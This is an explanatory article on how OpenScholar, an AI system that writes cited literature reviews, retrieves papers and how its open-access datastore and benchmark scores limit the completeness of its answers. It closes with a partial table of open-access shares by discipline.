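# What OpenScholar cannot read: how its open-access paper collection limits AI-written literature reviews

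## How OpenScholar answers a question, and what open access means

OpenScholar is a free, open-source AI system that answers scientific questions by searching a datastore of research papers and writing a short literature review with citations. Researchers at the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it with colleagues at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of North Carolina, the University of Illinois and Meta. They released it on 19 November 2024, and *Nature* published the work on 4 February 2026, according to the University of Washington. The preprint that introduced the system, *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), describes the datastore as 45 million open-access papers, which anyone can read online without paying. If a paper is paywalled, meaning that its full text requires a subscription or a payment, the system has only its abstract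 or none of it.

Suppose a meteorologist asks OpenScholar what researchers have found about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The reply runs to a few paragraphs and cites nine or ten papers, about the average that Asai and colleagues counted for computer science questions. The meteorologist opens every cited paper and finds that each one exists and supports the sentence it is attached to. This check doesn't show which relevant papers the answer left out. To find that out, the meteorologist would need a separate list of the relevant literature.

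Such a list exists for this topic because a team of meteorologists had already searched for the phrase systematically and collected 102 articles. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used the list to test five AI search tools in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* OpenScholar was not among them, but the results show how much the meteorologist could miss. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, named 42 articles, all of them on the list, so its precision, the share of returned results that are relevant, was 100%. Its recall, the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, was only 41%. A reader could not have told from the 42 titles that another 60 were missing. When Codex ran the same prompt again with a university library login, it found 82 articles, which raised its recall to 80%.

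Not all of the 60 missed articles mattered, since 84 of the 102 on the list mention the plume only in passing. But only four are specifically about the plume, and there is one of these that none of the five tools named.

High precision with low recall is common in this kind of software. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on AI-assisted search, records it for Elicit, another AI research assistant, in comparisons with completed review searches. The OpenScholar paper also reports "citation recall", but this measures the share of an answer's statements that have a supporting citation, so an answer could score perfectly and still omit most of the literature.

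### From question to cited answer

OpenScholar uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first looks up relevant text and gives it to a language model along with the question. The model can then write from those documents and cite them. Without retrieval, a language model writes from what it learned in training and often invents references when asked for them.

Before OpenScholar could take questions, Asai and colleagues cut the main text of each paper in the datastore into passages of up to 250 words and put the paper's title in front of each passage. A small neural network then converted every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When someone asks a question, the same network converts it into a vector, and the system picks the 100 passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

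OpenScholar supplements this search with two others. In the first, a language model turns the question into keywords, and Semantic Scholar, Ai2's index of academic papers, supplies the abstracts of the ten most-cited matches for each keyword. The second is a web search of academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed, which yields up to ten more papers. OpenScholar takes the full text of those that are open access and only the abstracts of the rest.

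By now there may be between a hundred and a thousand candidate passages, too many for the model to use well. A second network, the reranker, processes the question and each passage together to score the passage for relevance. This is slower than comparing ready-made vectors but better at telling which passages are relevant. Citations to a paper also raise its passages somewhat in the ranking, and no paper may contribute more than three passages. In the authors' tests, the language model received the ten best passages for questions that needed several papers. The first draft therefore rests on between four and ten papers, and this design would leave out some relevant work even if every paper were free.

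The language model uses these passages to write a draft with citations. It then writes up to three sentences of feedback on the draft, such as a note that the answer covers results from only one type of task and should add others. If the feedback is about missing content, the model also writes a new search query, the system retrieves more passages, and the model revises the draft. Finally, the model checks the claims that need support against the retrieved passages and adds missing citations.

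Asai and colleagues condense the core of this into one line:

y, **C** = G(x, R(x, **D**))

Here x is the question and **D** is the datastore. The retriever, R, selects passages from **D** that are relevant to x. The generator, G, is the language model that turns the question and those passages into an answer y with a set of citations **C**. By definition, each citation in **C** corresponds to a passage that R supplied, so OpenScholar cannot cite a paper that retrieval cannot supply. Replacing G with a stronger model may improve the writing and the use of the passages, but it adds nothing to **D**. The feedback step has the same limit, because any query the model writes to fill a gap in its draft goes through the same searches.

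The real system departs slightly from the formula in two ways. First, the two supplementary searches lie outside **D** and can return the abstract of a paywalled paper, which OpenScholar can then cite based only on that abstract. Second, the model sometimes generates citations from its training rather than from retrieved papers, as Asai (2024) acknowledges in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, the post that announced the release. Some of the papers cited this way may not exist. The public demo shows these citations without a link, so it is worth looking up any unlinked citation before relying on it.

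OpenScholar can also pick up a paywalled finding from an open paper that describes it, and it then cites the open paper. Asai lists a fault of this kind, in which the system may cite a paper that mentions a method and miss the paper that proposed it. The post does not attribute this to paywalls, and poor ranking could also cause it, but a paywalled original is an obvious way for it to happen.

In the limitations section of the preprint, Asai and colleagues state that OpenScholar "does not use license-protected papers during inference time", meaning while it is answering a question. They mention ongoing discussions about fair use of data in such systems and leave the proper inclusion of copyrighted content to future work. In the post, Asai writes that the lack of paywalled papers can "significantly degrade" answers in fields where such papers are more common, but does not quantify the loss.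 Asai suggests letting the system use these papers while restricting verbatim copying and linking to the publisher's site.

At launch, the public demo was narrower than the full system. It searched only open-access computer science papers, as Price (2024) pointed out in *Research Tools (Prototype)*, so the meteorologist would have got little from it. Later tools from the same institute keep the same division between full text and abstracts. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) names Scholar QA as a successor to OpenScholar. According to Scholar QA's documentation, the software retrieves passages from an index of open papers and supplements them with abstracts from a keyword search.

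### What counts as open access

"License-protected" is imprecise, because a paper under a Creative Commons licence is also licensed, and that licence is meant to let other people use the text. The rights that come with a free paper are what matter, and definitions of open access differ on them.

The strict definition of open access dates from 2002. The Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) explains that it allows readers not only to read articles but also to copy and distribute them, "crawl them for indexing, pass them as data to software", and use them for any other lawful purpose. A looser definition requires only that the text be free to read. The review *Discipline-specific open access publishing practices and barriers to change* adopts this definition and treats reuse rights as a matter of degree. *Open access*, the help page of a large public index of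 scholarly works called OpenAlex, does the same. OpenAlex counts a work as open if its full text is available at some web address without payment or login. By that test, about 121 million of its roughly 322 million works (37%) are open. They come in several forms, which people in the field name by colour.

| Form | What is free, and where | Licence to reuse | Share of works in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
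| Publisher open access ("gold", or "diamond" if authors pay no fee) | Every article in the journal, on the publisher's site | Normally an open one | 10% |
| Hybrid | Individual articles in a subscription journal, usually in return for a fee | An open one | 3% |
| Free to read without a licence ("bronze") | Individual articles in a subscription journal, for as long as the publisher chooses | None that OpenAlex can identify | 4% |
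| Repository copy ("green") | A copy in a university or subject archive, while the publisher charges for its own | Any, or none | 21% |
| Closed | No full text without payment or login | Not applicable | 63% |

Preprints, the versions that authors post before peer review, have no row of their own. OpenAlex treats preprint servers as repositories, so it counts a preprint as a repository copy even when no journal version exists. The green row holds more than half of all open papers, and Unpaywall, a service that locates free copies of papers, notes that a green copy may be the published version or a preprint. A system that has a green copy may therefore have an earlier draft with different numbers.

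In the index, 37% of works are free to read, but the share with an open licence that permits reuse is considerably lower. Gold, diamond and hybrid works normally carry such a licence, and they total about 41 million, or 13% of the index. Some of the 66 million green works also carry one, but the green label does not show which.

The labels can also understate how open an article is. *The state of OA*, a 2018 study that sorts articles in much the same way, gives each article only one label, and a copy on the publisher's site takes precedence over a copy in a repository. An article labelled bronze may therefore have a properly licensed copy in a repository. Bronze is also the least dependable form of open access. The publisher has made no agreement with the authors, and *Open access journal publication in health and medical research and open science* points out that it can put such articles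 back behind the paywall at any time.

Some papers become free only after an embargo, a fixed delay during which only the publisher provides the text. The Budapest initiative does not regard delayed access as open access, though it prefers it to a permanent paywall. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to allow a delay of 12 months. For manuscripts accepted on or after 1 July 2025, it requires free access on the day of publication, according to the Becker Medical Library's *NIH Public Access Policy for Publications*. The datastore that Ai2 released holds papers up to October 2024, so the change came too late to affect it. An article published in the spring of 2024 under a 12-month embargo became free some months after that cut-off.

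The form a free paper takes hardly matters to someone reading it on a screen, but it matters a lot to anyone building a datastore, who has to copy the text, cut it up and store it. Permission to read does not automatically include permission to do that. (Whether copyright law sometimes allows it anyway is a separate question.) Anyone can read the articles in PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical papers at the US National Library of Medicine. But according to PubMed Central's *PMC Open Access Subset*, only some of them are available for text mining and other reuse, and the archive prohibits bulk downloading except through four of its own services. Under the NIH policy, authors who deposit a manuscript grant NIH the right to make it public, as the Becker Medical Library explains, but anyone else who wants to mine the text still has to check the licence on the individual article.

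Canada's federal research funders now ask for both rights. Their revised policy, quoted by Downes (2026) in *Tri-Agency Open Access Policy on Publications (2026)*, requires a free copy at the time of publication and, as a separate condition, an open licence on it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Guidance and Frequently Asked Questions (2026 Tri-Agency Open Access Policy on Publications)* (2026) states that the policy covers articles from grants awarded from 1 January 2027, so it does not cover papers already behind a paywall.

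## What the collection holds in full, in abstract and not at all

OpenScholar's datastore has about 45 million records, and most of them contain only a title and an abstract. Probably about 10 million contain the body of a paper. That figure is an estimate from the number of passages, because Ai2 documents the exact split for an earlier version of the collection but not for this one.

A paper reaches the datastore in stages. Semantic Scholar first collects the paper, or at least a record of it. If the paper is open, its full text can go into S2ORC, the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus. A third collection, peS2o, combines cleaned full texts from S2ORC with cleaned abstracts from Semantic Scholar. OpenScholar's developers then cut peS2o into passages to make the datastore. Many papers never reach the datastore, and many others reach it only as abstracts.

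### From Semantic Scholar to S2ORC

Semantic Scholar gets its papers from publishers, from archives such as arXiv and PubMed, from other indexes and by crawling the web. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *S2ORC* how they built the first version of the corpus from these papers. They began with about 200 million papers but only 31.3 million PDFs. They then removed papers without a title or an author, some 80 million papers with fewer than 100 characters of text, and 15.2 million papers not mainly in English. The finished corpus had 81.1 million papers, of which 28.9 million had a PDF.

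Lo and colleagues kept the body text of a paper only if it came from arXiv, the ACL Anthology (an archive of computational linguistics) or PubMed Central's open subset, or if Unpaywall listed it as open access. Only 8.1 million papers, 10% of the corpus, qualified. From the other 20.8 million PDFs, they kept the list of references but not the body text. The Unpaywall condition, as they state it, does not require a reuse licence, so an article that was merely free to read could qualify.

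A paywalled article could also enter the corpus through a preprint. Semantic Scholar groups the versions of a paper, and where a group had several PDFs, Lo and colleagues preferred one from an open source. They took the title, year and journal from the publisher where they could. The corpus can therefore contain the text of an arXiv preprint under the details of the journal article. A user who follows OpenScholar's citation to the journal may be checking the answer against a version that is not in the corpus.

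S2ORC has changed since 2019. According to Ai2's project page, a July 2020 release raised the number of full texts from 8 million to 12 million. It also relaxed the minimum-text rule, which raised the total from 81 million papers to 136 million. In January 2023 the team behind Semantic Scholar's public data service, which had rewritten the software, took over the corpus and now rebuilds it continuously. Ai2 warns that details may differ from the research version, and its page does not restate the open-access conditions. The four conditions certainly applied to the 2019 corpus, but it is only a reasonable guess that they applied to the text that went into OpenScholar.

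### What peS2o keeps

Ai2 made peS2o to train language models, which need large amounts of clean English prose, and this purpose explains several of its gaps. Soldaini and Lo (2023), in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)*, give each record one of two source labels. The label "s2orc" marks a full paper from S2ORC, and "s2ag" marks a record with only the title and abstract, taken from Semantic Scholar's general catalogue. The two kinds of record had to pass different tests.

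| | Full papers (s2orc) | Abstract-only records (s2ag) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | English |
| Publication date | After 1969 | After 1969 |
| Length | At least 500 words and five paragraphs | Abstract of 50 to 1,000 words |
| Open access | Tested earlier, for S2ORC | No test listed |
| Papers before these tests, January 2023 | 11.3 million | 91.1 million |
| Papers left in version 2 | 8.3 million | 30.7 million |

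Filtering removed about a quarter of the full texts and two-thirds of the abstracts. Version 1 of peS2o lost far fewer abstracts and kept 59.5 million. The only change Soldaini and Lo describe for version 2 is a filter for scanning errors, which removes an abstract if too many of its words contain stray spaces. Many of the papers it removed were presumably sound but had badly scanned abstracts.

The date test removes everything from before 1970, because Soldaini and Lo found that the text of older papers often came from scans with errors that could not be fixed. For a question about the history of a method, the datastore therefore lacks any work from before 1970, even if it is free online. The length tests require full papers to have an abstract and at least 500 words, and abstract-only records to have an abstract of at least 50 words. A 200-word correction notice with no abstract fails both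 tests, so the datastore can contain a paper without its correction.

Even the full papers lack their figures, tables and references. Soldaini and Lo extracted the text from PDFs with a program called Grobid and kept only section headings and paragraphs. Suppose an open paper on the Spanish plume, the weather pattern from the earlier example, has a table of storms by year but mentions only the overall trend in its text. OpenScholar could then report the trend from its datastore but not the yearly numbers.

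### How many of the 45 million records are full papers

Version 2 of peS2o has 38.97 million records, of which 8.29 million (21%) are full papers. OpenScholar's released datastore comes from version 3, whose share of full papers is harder to find. The file list of Ai2's *peS2o* includes a version 3 folder, but Soldaini and Lo's description covers nothing after version 2, and neither does a later copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *pes2o*.

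Version 3 of the datastore has too few passages to consist mainly of full papers. Asai and colleagues count 234 million passages, or 5.2 per record. At 250 words per passage, the average record has at most 1,300 words, while the full papers in version 2 average about 4,400. If version 3 consisted mainly of full papers, it would need roughly 800 million passages.

To estimate the mix, let *f* be the share of records that are full papers and *k* the number of passages in an average full paper. Assume that each abstract fills one passage. Then

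*f* × *k* + (1 − *f*) × 1 = 5.2, which gives *f* = 4.2 / (*k* − 1).

If a full paper fills 20 passages, *f* is 22%, or about 10 million papers. If it fills 28 (about 7,000 words), *f* falls to 16%, or 7 million. Going by the word counts for version 2, a paper has 4,400 words and fills about 18 passages, which raises *f* to 25%, or 11 million.

The assumption about abstracts and the passage count are both approximate. The average abstract in version 2 has 194 words and fits into one passage, but some are longer than 250 words and need two or more. Allowing for these lowers the estimate slightly. Asai and colleagues give 237 million passages in their introduction, which Asai rounds to about 250 million in the launch post. Using the higher figure would raise the estimate from 22% to 24%.

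The result fits what Soldaini and Lo report for version 2. If version 3 had kept the same proportions, it would hold 9.6 million of its 45 million papers (21%) in full. The true number is unlikely to be much above 11 million, because Ai2's newer research assistant, Asta, indexes the full text of only about 12 million papers.

Anyone with enough disk space could replace this estimate with a count. The version 3 files are public, and every record in peS2o should have a source label, so a short program could tally the two labels if version 3 still uses the format that Soldaini and Lo describe.

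### What "open-access" means in the 45 million

Soldaini and Lo do not say whether the abstract-only records include paywalled papers. They describe peS2o as a collection of "creative open-access academic papers", and Asai writes that OpenScholar's datastore includes only open-access papers. Ai2 repeated the phrase "45 million open-access scientific papers" in February 2026 when it announced the publication in *Nature*.

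The claim of 45 million open-access papers is hard to take literally because of how Ai2 assembled the abstracts. Soldaini and Lo list tests for the abstracts' language, length, date and text quality, but none for access. The abstracts come from Semantic Scholar's general catalogue, which includes paywalled papers because publishers usually supply their abstracts free of charge. In the 2019 version of S2ORC, 73.4 million papers had an abstract from the publisher, but Lo and colleagues could identify only 8.1 million as open and supply their text. The datastore therefore very likely contains abstracts of millions of paywalled papers. The figure of 45 million makes more sense as a count of records whose stored text is free to read, even if that text is only an abstract.

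A paper that the collection holds only as an abstract is not necessarily paywalled. Semantic Scholar may have had no PDF of an open paper, or the text may have failed one of peS2o's tests.

Many free-to-read papers are probably missing from the datastore in full. OpenAlex lists 121 million free-to-read works, about twelve times the estimated number of full papers in the datastore. The comparison is rough because OpenAlex includes works in every language, works from before 1970 and many items that are not research papers. But those works would have to make up more than 100 million of the total for paywalls alone to explain what the datastore lacks. The share of a field's papers that are open is therefore an upper limit on the share the datastore holds in full, and probably a generous one.

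Full papers are a minority of the records but supply most of the passages. With 10 million full papers, the other 35 million records contribute about 35 million passages, or 15% of the total, and the full papers contribute the remaining 85%. When OpenScholar looks for the 100 passages closest to a question, a full paper has about twenty passages that could match, while an abstract-only record usually has one.

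### Other ways for a paywalled paper to get in

The datastore is fixed at its cut-off date, but OpenScholar's two supplementary searches run when someone asks a question. They can find newer papers and papers that failed peS2o's tests. What they return depends on which search finds the paper.

| Route | What it supplies for an open paper | What it supplies for a paywalled paper | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
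| Datastore | Passages from the full text if peS2o has it, otherwise the abstract | The abstract, if peS2o has it | The 100 closest passages |
| Semantic Scholar search | The abstract | The abstract | The ten most-cited papers for each keyword |
| Web search | The full text | The abstract | Ten results |

OpenScholar searches Semantic Scholar by keyword because Semantic Scholar's search handles long questions badly. It then takes the ten most-cited matches, which favours older papers because citations take years to build up. For a broad keyword such as "severe thunderstorms", a paywalled article from last year would have almost no chance of being included. It would have a better chance with "Spanish plume", which matches far fewer papers. But a language model chooses the keywords, so a user can influence them only through the wording of the question.

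OpenScholar can get the full text of a paper published after the datastore's cut-off only through its web search, which uses a commercial service called You.com, and only if the paper is open access. With ten results per search, it can fill a few gaps in an answer but cannot make up for a missing year of research.

Suppose a subscription journal published a study of the Spanish plume in March 2024 and no free copy exists. Version 3 of the datastore may have the abstract as a single passage, and either of the live searches may find it, but OpenScholar has nothing beyond the abstract. To influence the first draft, the abstract must rank among the ten best passages, against passages from the bodies of open papers. It probably won't rank that high if it doesn't mention the finding the user asked about.

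A paper without a free copy can also be missing altogether if peS2o has no record of it and neither search returns it.

### Versions and cut-off dates

How much OpenScholar can find also depends on which version of the collection it searches. The numbers below come from different years and are not all counts of the same thing, but they show how much the versions differ.

| Collection | Latest papers | Records | Full texts |
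|---|---|---|---|
| peS2o version 2, used in the published evaluation | January 2023 | 39 million | 8.3 million |
| peS2o version 3, used in the newer datastore | October 2024 | 45 million | About 10 million (estimate) |
| Public demo at launch | Not stated | More than 1 million, in computer science only | Not stated |
| Asta | Not stated | 100 to 108 million abstracts | About 12 million |

Asai and colleagues evaluated the system with version 2 because they had built their models and most of their test questions before version 3 was ready. The scores in the preprint therefore describe a collection that ends in January 2023, although they introduce OpenScholar with the 45 million papers of version 3. They also compared the two versions briefly by running their computer science questions against both and checking the publication years of the top 20 papers. Version 3 returned many papers from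 2023 and 2024, which shows that the retriever, trained on version 2, can find newer papers without further training. The comparison does not show whether the answers improved, and they did not report how many of the retrieved papers were full texts.

Both datastores are available for download, so someone who runs a private copy of OpenScholar should check which one it uses. With version 2, papers published after January 2023 can come only from the live searches. Version 3 has a cutoff of October 2024, so as of December 2026 it lacks more than two years of research.

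The demo's launch page, which Price quotes, advertised "1M+ open access computer science papers", about 2% of the 45 million in the announcement.

Most people who now use Ai2's tools for this purpose probably use Asta, whose report-writing tool grew out of Scholar QA. AIwire (2025) says Asta's search tool covers more than 200 million papers and can search the full text of the open-access ones. Ai2 says the tool's index covers more than 225 million papers and includes the full text of more than 12 million, divided into over 285 million passages. By Ai2's figures, the index covers nearly twenty times as many papers as Asta can search in full.

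For the reports themselves, Ai2 cites an index of 100 million abstracts and another of 12.4 million full texts. *Asta*, a page on the website of ZBW, a German economics library, gives the figures as 108 million and 12 million. Asta has about three times as many abstracts as OpenScholar is estimated to have, but perhaps only a quarter more full texts. Its main advantage in coverage is having at least an abstract for many papers that OpenScholar's datastore lacks. A paywalled paper is more likely to turn up in Asta than in OpenScholar, but usually only as an abstract.

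Papers that Asta can search in full received 85% of the citations in its answers from mid-March to the end of September 2025, according to Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta*. Yet they make up only about 11% of the papers with searchable abstracts, assuming each of them also has an abstract in the index. They may be cited more because a full text has many more passages that could match a question, but they may also be more relevant to what Asta's users ask.

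## What OpenScholar's published scores say about completeness

Asai and colleagues evaluated OpenScholar on ScholarQABench, their own set of questions and scoring methods. Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers to 108 questions with answers that experts had written. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it ran on its own small language model, called 8B, and 70% of the time when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the answers are useful but weak evidence that they are complete, because neither the scientists nor the automatic scoring compared them with a full list of the relevant papers. The Spanish plume test made that comparison for other tools.

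### What the benchmark contains

ScholarQABench has 2,967 questions that need several papers to answer. What the experts supplied with each question determines what the benchmark can test.

| Field | Questions | What experts supplied with each question | What the scores cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 100 | A list of points a good answer needs | Content and citations |
| Biomedicine | 1,451 | Nothing | Citations only |
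| Neuroscience | 1,308 | Nothing | Citations only |
| Mixed (computer science, physics, biomedicine) | 108 | A written answer with citations | Citations, writing and breadth |

Asai and colleagues also give a total of 208 expert-written answers, which seems to combine the 108 written answers with the 100 lists of points. The other 2,759 questions, 93% of the total, have nothing to check an answer's content against. Six experts wrote these questions by picking a paper and imagining what its authors might have wanted to know. The experts also estimated whether each answer would need 1, 10, 100 or more than 1,000 papers, but the scoring doesn't use these estimates.

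The benchmark also includes three older question sets in which each question can be answered from a single paper. Two of these, SciFact and PubMedQA, come from the abstracts of biomedical papers, so a system could do well on them without the full text of any paper.

The benchmark has no questions from the social sciences and few from engineering. Asai and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other fields, "particularly those with more restricted access to paper data". OpenScholar's restriction to open papers would matter most in those fields.

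### Citation accuracy

Citation F1 is the main score for citations and the only score for most of the questions. It combines citation recall (how many statements have the support they need) with citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement and are necessary to it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A language model checks each sentence against its cited passages, so papers that the answer leaves out do not affect the score.

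Suppose eight trials have tested a drug for migraine, four of them free to read and four paywalled. An answer describes the four free trials in four sentences, each with a citation that supports it. Precision, recall and F1 are all 100%, but the answer misses half the trials. Now suppose the answer adds a sentence about a fifth trial. The system has only that trial's abstract, which doesn't support the sentence. The answer now covers five of the eight trials, but its F1 falls to 80%.

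The published results also show that systems with more accurate citations don't always cover a topic more broadly. On the 108 mixed questions, Asai and colleagues compared both versions of OpenScholar with GPT-4o without retrieval and with PaperQA2, a rival literature-review system. PaperQA2 had the highest citation F1 of the four (47) but the lowest automatic score for coverage (3.5 out of 5). Its answers averaged only 167 words and three citations. GPT-4o scored higher for coverage (3.9), although its citation F1 was below 1.

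Asai and colleagues correctly describe OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with that of human experts, but OpenScholar and the experts both have an F1 of only about 43. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too strict because it ignores support from a citation in a neighbouring sentence.

A better model can raise citation F1 without any new papers. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, reports a test in which a much larger model, GLM-5, used a simple keyword search of OpenScholar's datastore. Its F1 was 67.0 in biomedicine and 68.5 in neuroscience, compared with 55.9 and 63.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version of OpenScholar. The scores rose again, to 73.8 and 79.4, when the researchers replaced the datastore with their own search of Europe PMC, a life-sciences archive. They attribute the second gain to better evidence. But their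 system also has only the abstract of any paper without open full text, so the higher scores don't show that the paywall gap has narrowed.

### Key points in computer science

The 100 computer science questions come closest to testing an answer's content. For each one, two annotators listed the "key ingredients" of a correct answer. Their instructions allowed about 40 minutes to search the literature and another 20 to 50 minutes to read answers from four AI services and revise the list. The lists averaged 4.4 ingredients. For example, for a question about datasets for testing software that infers types in Python code, an essential ingredient was a list of the public datasets with a short description of each.

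A language model then grades each answer:

score = 0.4 × general quality + 0.6 × key ingredients

General quality includes length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources. Essential ingredients count twice as much as optional ones.

This score can show that an answer lacks a point the annotators considered important, but not that it lacks a finding they overlooked themselves. If their search missed a paywalled paper, and its finding wasn't in the AI answers either, omitting that finding probably doesn't lower OpenScholar's score. An answer can also earn credit for a point by citing a review article instead of the original study.

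The annotators did not fully agree on what an answer needed. For ten questions, two annotators wrote separate lists of requirements, and Asai and colleagues graded the same AI answers against both. The two sets of scores, excluding the general-quality part, had a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also found that annotators often asked for background that the question didn't strictly require, which language models are good at supplying.

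GPT-4o scored 45.0 on these questions with no papers and 57.7 as part of OpenScholar. Since the whole datastore and the rest of OpenScholar together added only 12.7 points, the effect of missing some paywalled papers could be too small to notice in a test of 100 questions.

The most prominent accuracy claim in the *Nature* paper comes from this part of the benchmark. In the abstract, which Price (2026) reproduces in *Journal Article*, Asai and colleagues report that the 8B version beats GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness. These figures match the point differences between its score of 51.1 and their scores of 45.0 and 45.6. The claim therefore covers 100 questions in computer science, where many papers are free on arXiv.

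### The comparison with experts

People judged the answers to only the 108 mixed questions. The experts who wrote the human answers were doctoral students and postdocs with at least three years of research experience. They could use Google Scholar and similar search tools but no language models. The raters, 12 of whom had also written answers, never judged answers to their own questions.

| | Rater preferred the system | Tie | Rater preferred the expert | Average words | Average citations |
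|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | 716 | 9.8 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 51% | 12% | 37% | 579 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 32% | 14% | 54% | 281 | 3.8 |
| Expert | – | – | – | 290 | 6.0 |

The experts spent an average of 57 minutes on each answer, cited fewer papers than OpenScholar and lost to it mainly because their answers covered less. They worked at US research institutions, so many of them probably had access to subscription journals. OpenScholar can therefore outperform a hurried expert even though it works mostly from open-access papers. This is a strong argument for using it when someone has an hour to get an overview of an unfamiliar topic.

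Length explains only part of the preference. When Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of its OpenScholar answers to about 333 words, raters still preferred them to the expert's answer or called a tie in 75% of cases. (The answers in the *Nature* version are longer. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) gives averages of 1,447 and 706 words for OpenScholar's two versions and 424 for the experts.)

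All the AI systems in the comparison date from 2024. Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, notes that the models OpenScholar beat are now obsolete and that it hasn't been tested against newer ones, including commercial "deep research" tools. The win rates are still valid as a comparison with experts who had an hour, but they don't show whether OpenScholar is more complete than a current alternative.

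### How raters judged coverage

Raters scored coverage from 1 to 5. A 5 required a thorough overview with "a diverse range of papers and viewpoints", and a 4 allowed for a few missing minor areas or papers. Raters therefore had to know what was missing, but they had no list of the relevant papers. They spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, and reading the two answers would have taken most of that time.

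The coverage scores also seem to depend on which answers the rater is comparing. The reported differences imply that the same expert answers averaged about 4.3 when compared with those of GPT-4o alone, but only about 3.5 when compared with those of OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Different raters may account for some of the drop, but a count of relevant papers in the expert answers would have been the same both times. The shortened OpenScholar answers, rated on fewer questions, averaged 4.6, slightly more than the 4.4 for the full-length ones, even though a summary presumably covers no more of the literature than the text it summarises.

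In one published example, an answer scored high for coverage but lacked what the question asked for. The question was which recent experiments had verified the Casimir force, a weak attraction between surfaces very close together. The expert described experiments from 2017, 2019 and 2021. OpenScholar with GPT-4o cited none of these, and its citations that show a year run from 2006 to 2012. The rater gave both answers 5 for coverage but preferred the expert's because OpenScholar's experiments were "too outdated". The datastore in this test ran to January 2023, so its cut-off date doesn't explain the omission. A paywall or poor ranking could have caused it.

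In another example, about cooling tiny levitated particles, the rater preferred OpenScholar's answer for its detail but found some of its papers unrepresentative because it cited theoretical papers for experimental techniques. Asai and colleagues report that other raters also found cited papers outdated or less relevant than more representative work. They analysed 59 of the raters' written explanations for their preferences and found that 29% mentioned coverage but only 9% mentioned citations, a category that included whether the answer cited the key papers.

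Later work at Ai2 suggests that experts' overall preferences between answers are a poor guide to coverage. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to the computer science questions, including its separate score for the share of necessary points that an answer contains. In two small samples, experts' overall preferences agreed with this score in only about 25% of comparisons, but agreement rose to about 60% when the experts rated coverage directly. In a larger sample, overall preferences agreed with the score in 47% of comparisons.

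Even this newer score depends on a list of necessary points, which a language model now generates. *AstaBench* (2025), the paper that introduced ScholarQA-CS2, calls coverage harder to assess than the benchmark's other measures because someone must first identify what a correct answer has to include. The citation scores in ScholarQA-CS2 can also penalise citing paywalled papers. A citation earns half credit if the system can supply only the source's title, which Hwang and colleagues note can happen because of copyright restrictions. An answer might therefore score better without such a paper.

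### Comparisons with systems that can read more

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of PaperQA2 that is more sensitive to a missing paper. The test has 248 questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and it checks whether the system cites the specific paper behind each question. A system without the full text of that paper should usually fail, so the test can reveal individual missing papers. It doesn't measure how much of a whole literature a review includes. The human comparison group could use their institutions' journal subscriptions.

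When Asai and colleagues ran PaperQA2 on ScholarQABench, they could not use its developers' collection of papers, which had not been released. Instead, they supplied PDFs suggested by OpenScholar's search and Semantic Scholar. They had no licensed papers to add and acknowledge that this may have weakened PaperQA2. Because PaperQA2 also lacked paywalled full text, OpenScholar's 5.5-point lead over it doesn't show how OpenScholar would compare with a system that had that text.

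OpenScholar did much worse in a test that required weighing evidence from several papers. *EMBL AI Librarian* tested it on 419 claims about interactions between proteins and other molecules. Experts had already established whether the literature supported each claim. OpenScholar's verdict matched theirs 43% of the time, compared with 75% for ProClaim, a system built for this task and using the same language model. Missing papers may have contributed, but so may OpenScholar's search or the fact that it was designed to write reviews rather than give verdicts.

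Outside commentators also noted the collection's limits when *Nature* published the work. The news story in *Science* listed the missing paywalled literature among its caveats, according to *Open-source AI for science*, a post by WING, a research group at the National University of Singapore. *Nature*'s own news story, which Price excerpts, describes the system as limited by the scope of its database.

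Min-Yen Kan, who leads the Singapore group, told *Science* that using such tools instead of primary sources can be dangerous because nuances may be lost. According to NUS Computing's *Open-source AI program can answer science questions better than humans* (2026), Kan considers this more acceptable in a fast-moving field like AI than in psychiatry, where patients' health is at stake.

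## Estimating how much of a field OpenScholar can read

The full-text ceiling is the largest share of a field's relevant papers that OpenScholar could read in full, which is the share that are free to read. Worldwide, the ceiling is between 38% and 52% for research from 2024, depending on the broad area of science, and between 25% and 34% for articles of all years. These ranges are too general for judging a single answer, but a user can estimate the ceiling for one field by checking how many papers in a random sample of about 200 are free to read.

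### How the disciplines differ

France has some of the most detailed recent figures by discipline. *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2024* (2025), from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, gives the share of 2023 publications with at least one author at a French institution that was free to read in December 2024. The last two columns overlap because a paper can be free both in a repository and on the publisher's site.

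| Discipline | Free to read | Free in a repository | Free from the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 67% | 42% |
| Chemistry | 78% | 64% | 53% |
| Physics and astronomy | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Basic biology | 77% | 61% | 63% |
| Earth science and ecology | 71% | 53% | 58% |
| Computer science | 65% | 52% | 31% |
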